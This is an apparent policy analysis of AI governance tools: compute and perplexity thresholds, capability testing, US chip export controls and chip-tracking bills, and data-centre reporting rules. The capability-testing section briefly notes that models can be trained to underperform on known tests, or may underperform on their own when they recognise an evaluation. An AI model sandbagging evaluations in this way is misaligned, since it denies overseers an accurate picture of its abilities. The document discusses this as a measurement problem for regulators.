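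None of the thresholds Ansari examined counts the inference compute a model uses to answer customers, although the EU's total does include inference used to generate private training data. Adding customer inference to the total would be awkward because a single dangerous answer would barely change it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Even if a user allowed 10,000 times as much, or 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, it would take 4.5 million such answers to equal the original training run. The total would also be highest for the most popular services, which people mostly use to write emails and code.

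The deeper problem with a threshold that counts inference compute, Ord points out, is that it would depend on how someone uses the model. A developer could comply at release and fall into a different legal category a month later because a customer built an agent that ran for a week on one task. He suggests that adding a second, lower training threshold might make the approach workable. Regulators could also test a model with ample inference compute before deciding how dangerous it is, which would be a form of capability testing.

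### Distillation

A distilled model gets some of its ability from the compute used to train its larger "teacher" model. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor New York's amended RAISE Act counts that compute.

Counting all of the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total would go too far. If a company used a frontier model to write 10,000 practice questions for a customer-service bot, the bot's total would exceed 10^26 FLOP. The company may not know the teacher's total, since developers often keep it secret. Nearly every new model also learns something from earlier ones, because the internet now contains a lot of AI-written text. A workable rule would need to set a minimum amount of teaching below which the teacher's compute doesn't count, and only the developer would have good records of that amount.

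The best defense of compute thresholds against the problem of distillation is that a distilled model is trained from a larger one. If the distilled model can do something dangerous, the larger model could probably do it earlier, and its developer already had a duty to report. Regulators therefore get warning, but they gain no control over the distilled model, whose developer may be a different company in another country. For that company, the power to designate a model below the threshold matters more than the threshold itself. The European Commission has this power, but South Korea's ministry and California's attorney general do not.

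### Capability tests

A law could rely on direct tests of dangerous capabilities, like those in the classified American process for cyber skills. It would then cover small distilled models that have those capabilities and exempt large models that are harmless. Tests would also work for specialised models, for which FLOP is an especially weak guide to capability. Tools that work on biological sequences typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, who were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense in biology.

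But a model can't be tested before it exists, so regulators can't use test results to decide who must secure a training run. Results also depend on how the questions are worded and how hard the testers try. Failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, and a model may underperform on its own if it recognises the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of being evaluated as they improve.

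Tests also quickly stop being useful for distinguishing between models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no honest score can go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results. If a 2021 statute had set its threshold at 80% on MMLU, it would now cover a great many ordinary models and wouldn't help a regulator tell them apart.

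*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk is below some level. A test that the model nearly aces cannot show that. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

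Heim and Koessler consider a compromise, effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. In the earlier example, the model with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would have an effective compute of 10^26. They advise regulators against using it because someone must choose the benchmark that defines "equally good", and any faults in that benchmark carry over to the measure.

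### Thresholds on the company

A law can measure the developer's revenue or research spending instead of its models. Companies already record both figures in their accounts. The figures also cover activity that no single model's FLOP count reflects, such as failed experiments and unreleased models. Distillation inside a company doesn't change either figure.

Revenue is a weaker test than research spending because it measures sales of existing models, which have little to do with how dangerous the next one might be. But research spending needs a definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write one for compute in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and that experts would mostly apply in the same way. The simplest definition that does both is to count everything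 an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety and product work, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

The uncertain cases hardly matter when a threshold only triggers a rule. A company that spends $8 billion on research is above a $1 billion threshold however its lawyers classify the last few hundred million. These cases matter far more under a rule like California's proposed SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that goes to research, because the classification of each disputed hour of compute then affects what the company may do.

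Many laws combine the two approaches, and the result depends on whether a developer must meet both tests or either one. Consider a law that judges each model with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test of $500 million:

| Case | Over 10^26 FLOP? | Revenue over $500 million? | Covered if both are needed | Covered if either is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up with few customers trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes |
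| Large AI company distils a very capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain trains a small model to forecast sales | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up matches an older frontier model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No | No |

A law that requires both tests misses whatever either one misses, including the start-up and the distilled model. California's heavier duties have this form. A law that accepts either test covers the supermarket and would need a third criterion to exclude it. No combination of the two covers the last start-up, whose model could be as dangerous as any in the table except the first. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to start from the outcome they want. Spending is a sensible test for identifying who is building the most powerful systems, but no fact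 about a company is enough to find dangerous models wherever they are.

### Perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that sits between training compute and capability tests. Perplexity describes how well a pre-trained model predicts text. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that come next, and perplexity is the exponential of this loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

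Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has privately measured its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

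Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it improves when algorithms improve. The efficient model in the earlier example would have a much lower FLOP count than its predecessor but about the same perplexity. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller runs, which gives it some of compute's advantage of being available early.

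Kaplan welcomed the data on 4 December and published Anthropic's own curve, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, as the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o shows. Companies can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. A limit would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

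The third drawback is the most serious for a legal limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates its size by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve their pre-training would move staff and chips to other ways of improving their models.

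There is also no common scale yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If the first company's model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second's into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is about the difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics.

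Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this distortion. A regulator would still need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, and someone trustworthy to run the test. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI's essay of 22 November nor its follow-up eight days later provides for outside checks. Kaplan, however, raises the possibility of evaluators who work inside the companies. A government that already had such evaluators in place could use many better measures than perplexity.

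### What a threshold can support in law

How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what happens to a developer that crosses it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if a threshold for registration is too low, some companies do more paperwork than the legislature intended, but the government learns who is training large models. By contrast, the paper says that rules restricting how a company deploys a model need a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks, although compute and cost may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate models well themselves.

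Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger light, reversible duties and more direct measures of risk to trigger heavier ones. They would also let a developer drop a precaution once tests showed it was unnecessary. The EU largely follows this approach. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 has neither correction, which is tolerable because it mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Errors would have been much more serious if SB 1047's shutdown and audit duties, based on the same compute measure, had become law.

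Training compute below the threshold is not reliable evidence that a model is safe. If a small model causes harm and someone sues, the court should give no weight to the fact that its developer owed no reports. Heim and Koessler say that liability and criminal law should not depend on compute at all. Someone also needs the authority to change the threshold, and Bommasani and colleagues would let them replace the measure itself. Few legislatures have gone that far. The European Commission can add other indicators alongside FLOP, while California's technology department can only recommend new definitions.

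A cap requires a far more reliable measure than a reporting duty does. Few companies would redesign a training run to avoid reporting it, but many would do so to avoid a prohibition, using methods that the compute count misses. Counting reinforcement learning would prevent one form of avoidance, but companies could still use better algorithms. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a cap fixed at 10^27 FLOP would, after three years, permit a model that would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train today. To keep the permitted capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds each year, unless the cap also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

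## Export controls and security requirements for AI chips

Regulators would have to update a cap on training compute as algorithms improve. An export control largely avoids this problem because it is based on a chip's top speed, which is known when the chip leaves the factory. The United States has controlled AI chips this way since October 2022, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rules apply to the hardware itself, so a company that ships a listed chip to China without a licence breaks the law even if the buyer wants it for weather forecasting.

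### How the rule measures a chip

BIS publishes a list of controlled goods. AI chips have the entry 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies by length to make the results comparable. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

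1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives almost the same result. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The formula leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise twice the speed.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip is on the list if it meets any one of these tests:

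- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Without the density tests, Nvidia could have split the design into four smaller chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, and a buyer could have connected them. But each chip would have a quarter of the H100's area of 814 square millimetres, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the limit.

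To stay off the list, Nvidia made the H20, its chip for China, 85% slower at arithmetic than the H100. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It has the same silicon area as the H100, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, however, and the H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text, so the H20 is much more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

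A seller of a listed chip applies to BIS for a licence and identifies the buyer and the intended use. BIS reviews the application with the Defense, State and Energy departments, under a policy that depends on the destination. BIS nearly always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review". For some weaker chips and powerful gaming cards, the seller can instead give BIS 25 days' notice and wait to hear whether it needs a licence.

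TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and they may never enter the United States. American export controls apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one of these.

### From interconnect speed to a limit on countries

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, regardless of their density. Training a large model requires fast connections as well as fast arithmetic, because thousands of chips have to share their results constantly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its best chips but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connections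 evidently did not hinder training much.

In October 2023, BIS removed the connection test and added a performance density test. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies anywhere whose parent is based in China. In December 2024, it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to the export controls.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader rule, known as the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world, with broad exceptions for 18 close allies. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would still have faced refusal. Every other country would have had a standard allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s:

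790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Operating companies that met strict security standards and countries that reached an agreement with Washington could have exceeded this allocation. Even so, no other adopted rule has come as close to capping a country's computing capacity. At 16-bit precision, the allocation amounts to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half the capacity at which Executive Order 14110 required owners to report a single cluster.

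The diffusion rule also controlled some models, based on the compute used to train them. Companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, although the rule exempted parameters that anyone could download.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This also ended the general control on model parameters, but the government could still use export law against a particular model, as it did with the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models.

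### Sales to China since 2025

The administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it imposed a licence requirement that effectively banned sales of the H20, then allowed them a few months later. In December it announced that it would permit sales of the much stronger H200 and AMD's MI325X. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) attributes the reasoning for allowing sales to David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips to preserve American leverage, and that a ban would only help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers grow.

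In January 2026, BIS put the new policy into a rule that moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit is just above the chips that the administration had already decided to allow. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit, with the B200 at about 36,000.

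The rule limits shipments of each chip to 50% of its sales in the United States, and exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips. The government also collects a 25% tariff on chips bound for China. According to Khawam, the 50% limit would still let China acquire almost 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That is eighteen times the standard allocation the diffusion rule would have given a country such as Poland or India over three years. If all 900,000 ran together at 40% of their peak speed, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 16 days.

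Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam quotes, saw "significant verification challenges" in the certifications because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought no policy could both allow the sales and protect American security. The objection to the certifications is strong because a seller in California has little way to learn whether a Chinese cloud company's customer works for the army, and the companies most likely to buy include Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

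Sales have been much smaller than the limit allowed, partly because China's government told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and later told them to pause their H200 orders. Khawam suggests that it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and bargain for better chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

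BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese subsidiaries abroad may have bought Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had existed.

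### Three acts in the defence bill

Congress is close to making much of this law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Passage was expected within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text the day before. However, Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) notes that the House and Senate published separate versions and had not settled every difference.

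Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, but individual provisions can still be cut before passage. One of them, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the final text in 2025.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would take much of the discretion over chip licences away from the administration. The version Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025 covered any processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In June 2026, Mast offered a fuller version as an amendment to the defence bill. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sorts chips into two groups.

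"Covered" chips include any that meet one of the three existing tests, as well as chips with fast memory or fast connections, such as those that read memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. This would include the H20, which reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. The bill excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

Before BIS could license a covered chip for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, it would have to send the application to two congressional committees and wait at least 30 days. Congress could block the sale in that time with a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Khawam points out that arms sales have followed the same procedure since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales, and none has stopped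 one.

The certifications required with the application could matter more than the vote. BIS would have to certify that the sale would not harm the American lead over the country concerned in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity". This would make a country's total stock of compute a legal criterion, which it is not in the training-compute laws of Europe, California or South Korea. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer would not support that country's military or intelligence services, and explain how it knew.

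"Restricted" chips are those with a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. They also include any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets one of the three existing tests, so that a manufacturer can't avoid the restriction by designing a new chip with a TPP just below 21,000. BIS would have to refuse every application for restricted chips.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Rule for sales to China in 2026 | June text of the AI OVERWATCH Act |
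| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the three tests, but BIS separately required a licence in 2025 | Covered, because of its memory bandwidth |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence, case by case | Covered |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 22 | Licence, presumption of denial | Restricted |
| A new chip with the H200's specifications, first sold in 2027 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence, case by case | Restricted |
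| A new chip with the H20's specifications, first sold in 2027 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the three tests | Covered |

Khawam wrote of an earlier version that future chips "cannot be designed around the rules". The last row of the table shows an exception. The date rule covers only processing speed and density, not memory bandwidth, so a manufacturer could still make a new chip like the H20 and avoid automatic refusal. It would face a licence application and review by Congress, much more than the current list requires.

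The June text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and make BIS refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the length of the freeze would depend on when the administration submitted it. BIS could not change the technical thresholds until 24 months after Congress received the strategy.

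December's reports describe a ban on Blackwell-class chips for "at least 18 months", whereas the refusal of restricted chips in June had no end date. The negotiators seem to have set a minimum length for the ban and left open what happens afterwards. Faisal adds that the act now addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, which raises separate questions about cloud providers.

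In return, a "trusted United States person", presumably a large cloud company, could send chips to most of the world without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would have to meet security standards, check its customers, undergo annual audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its total processing performance in the United States.

### Locating a chip after it leaves

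An export licence controls only the sale of chips. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some relabelled with a fake company's name. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, facilitated the diversion of AI technology to China, though the company has denied wrongdoing, according to the Business Times. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

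The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way of detecting when advanced chips are moved somewhere they aren't allowed to be. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product sent abroad. Commerce would choose which mechanisms to accept, and these could be software, hardware or physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in an allowed location, including when they found signs of tampering.

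Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones perhaps not until the end of 2030. The original bill of May 2025 gave 180 days for the basic checks and said that Commerce "shall", not "may", impose the stronger ones. Rehman, who has no legal training, also sensibly objects that a buyer who knows when a "periodic" audit is coming can borrow chips for the day.

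The best-known technical method is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometres of distance:

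greatest distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a buyer in Singapore says its chips are there. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. That rules out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its closest. The same reply time in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the border is only about 150 kilometres away. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

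A quick reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the network may be congested. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline, and a missing reply could equally mean that the server is broken or the chip is in a warehouse. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, a small computer in Singapore can reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The method therefore works best for finding buyers who can't account for their chips, and someone still has to follow up with a physical inspection.

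CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, reaches much the same conclusion. It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favours a central ping-based system, supported by physical inspections, over video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. Pings cost less than inspections in the long run because the number of chips keeps growing. The study describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and predicts that the system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

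CSET was much less enthusiastic about the overall value. It found significant shortcomings that it thought had received too little attention. It advised letting companies try different methods before BIS required any particular one. It also recommended making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. Independence matters for enforcement because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers.

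In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

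Nvidia's own products provide better evidence. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. At the end of November 2026, it said it would require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States, known as neoclouds, to use the tool, which can also support American government audits. This makes it hard to argue that chips can't report their location at all. It is weaker evidence that the reports would remain reliable if a determined smuggler tried to defeat the tool, since it was built for honest customers. The association's word "untested" therefore still seems fair, but "infeasible" does not, at least for the act's basic requirement, which an exporter might meet with an audit.

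Tracking could also reduce Nvidia's sales. Chinese regulators summoned the company in 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, and buyers in other countries may not want hardware that responds to a server supervised by the US government. A system that reveals only a chip's rough distance from the server and cannot switch the chip off would be easier to accept than one that can disable it.

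### Machines and allied governments

The MATCH Act applies to chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that it would restrict the sale and servicing of machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own export controls. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

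Servicing is a sensitive point because these machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A ban on new sales leaves China with the machines it already has, but a refusal to service them could gradually reduce its factories' output. Equipment controls take longer to have an effect than chip controls, since blocking a lithography machine lowers China's chip production some years from now, while blocking a shipment of H200s lowers its computing capacity this year.

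The Netherlands and Japan already control exports of chip-making equipment. In January 2023, they reached an unpublished understanding with the United States. Since September 2023, the Dutch company ASML has needed a government licence to export its more advanced immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light. The Dutch government extended this requirement to two older models a year later. It has not allowed ASML to ship any of its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its export control list in July 2023. Exporters need individual permission to send these to most places outside a group of about 40 favoured destinations, and the rule does not name China.

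These are binding national laws, but each government decides what to license. When the United States extended its controls on foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable rules. The MATCH Act would set a time limit for allies to match US controls. It would probably bring allied rules closer together but lose some goodwill, since a Dutch company would need US permission to repair a Dutch machine. When lawmakers moved to put the three acts into the defence bill in July, the Chinese government called the acts a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

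The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest thing to a worldwide agreement. Its 42 member states coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. They agree on common lists of items, commit to controlling those items through their own laws, and share information about certain exports and licence refusals. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each member makes the final decision on its own export licences, so none can veto another's sale.

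Changes to the Wassenaar lists require consensus, which has been hard to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Wassenaar entry for computers uses adjusted peak performance, an older measure designed for scientific machines that do high-precision calculations, and does not include the American TPP tests. That leaves AI chips to national rules and to agreements among a few producing countries. Such agreements can be effective because few countries make the best equipment, but for the same reason any one of those countries could undermine the whole agreement.

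Pax Silica commits its members to even less. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners that included Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and another declaration followed in November 2026. The partners said they intend to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy, invest together, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". A partner government that licensed the export of an advanced machine to China would disappoint the others but break no treaty. Pax Silica may still make binding controls easier to agree on later, because it groups many of the countries that would have to adopt them.

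### The reach of a rule about chips

Current export rules don't limit what an American developer may build in the United States. A company in Texas can buy a million B200s and train a model with 10^28 FLOP without BIS's permission. The closest the AI OVERWATCH Act comes to a domestic condition is requiring trusted companies to keep half their capacity in the United States, which rewards them for building more there.

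The controls exist to preserve an American lead, and some of them would increase the compute available to American developers. The GAIN AI Act would have given those developers priority in buying chips. The June text of AI OVERWATCH similarly requires BIS to certify that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. These laws therefore do little to slow AI development worldwide, except to the extent that a weaker Chinese competitor makes American companies feel less hurried. They could also speed it up if developers with more chips train larger models.

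Even for China, the rules limit the speed of each chip but not the total amount of training. With 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, a developer would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The same number of H20s would take about 195 days, and the run would use more electricity and need more engineers. A developer that can get enough weaker chips, whether from Nvidia or Huawei, can still train a very large model. Controls on manufacturing equipment and memory therefore matter, because they affect how many chips of any kind China can make.

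The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make this record compulsory, partly because it might later help to verify a treaty. But the record would cover only exports, so it would omit most of the largest American clusters.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. If this applied inside the United States, a domestic developer would need the government's permission to use its own hardware. None of the three acts in the defence bill contains such a requirement.

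## Rules for data centres and cloud providers

Foster proposes a licence to operate chips, which would go much further than anything the United States has required of data centres. The closest requirement was a duty to report large clusters, which Executive Order 14110 introduced in October 2023 and President Trump ended in January 2025. No AI law in force in the EU, California or South Korea has an equivalent. Most rules that bind data centres concern electricity, water and land.

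### Reporting a cluster

The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. They did not need permission to build or run it. The order left the definition of such a cluster to the Commerce Department but set a provisional test. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

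An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which developers often use for training, so the speed test amounted to roughly 100,000 chips:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000

At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's separate threshold for models. The cluster test therefore covered anyone who could train a reportable model in about a month. A company with 25,000 H100s could train the same model in four months, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

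The order did not say how precise the operations had to be. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so if 8-bit operations counted, about 50,000 chips would have reached the threshold. The TPP measure in American export rules avoids this ambiguity.

The networking test excluded ordinary cloud sites, where thousands of machines run unrelated jobs and have less need for fast links. AI clusters passed it easily, since H100 servers typically have a 400 Gbit/s connection for each chip. The department's September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports would have raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The single-site condition was a bigger weakness, because a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centres would have had 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total, but neither site would have reached the computing threshold.

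When Trump revoked the order, the government lost a source of information about where the largest clusters were, but the order had never given it the power to limit them. The rules for cloud providers never got beyond a proposal, so Ansari overstates what the order achieved in arguing that it showed reporting by cloud providers was feasible, though untested against deliberate evasion.

### Identifying cloud customers

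Companies often train models on clusters they don't own. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own criteria, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the test above. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their addresses, payment details and IP addresses.

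The department published its proposal in January 2024. It combined these duties with a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. That rule came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021, the day before his first term ended.

The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs but left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the rule on identity checks.

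The Commerce Department's proposed reporting duty, which it did not adopt, would have covered only foreign customers. Amazon would have had to tell the government if a French company was training a very large model on its servers, but if the company was American, the government would have had to rely on that company's own report. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required cluster operators to identify any customer, American or foreign, who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off that customer's access.

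### What a provider can see

Cloud companies already collect much of the information that a reporting rule would need. According to Ansari, their billing and operating records show which chips a customer used and for how long, how the network connected them, and how much power and bandwidth they used.

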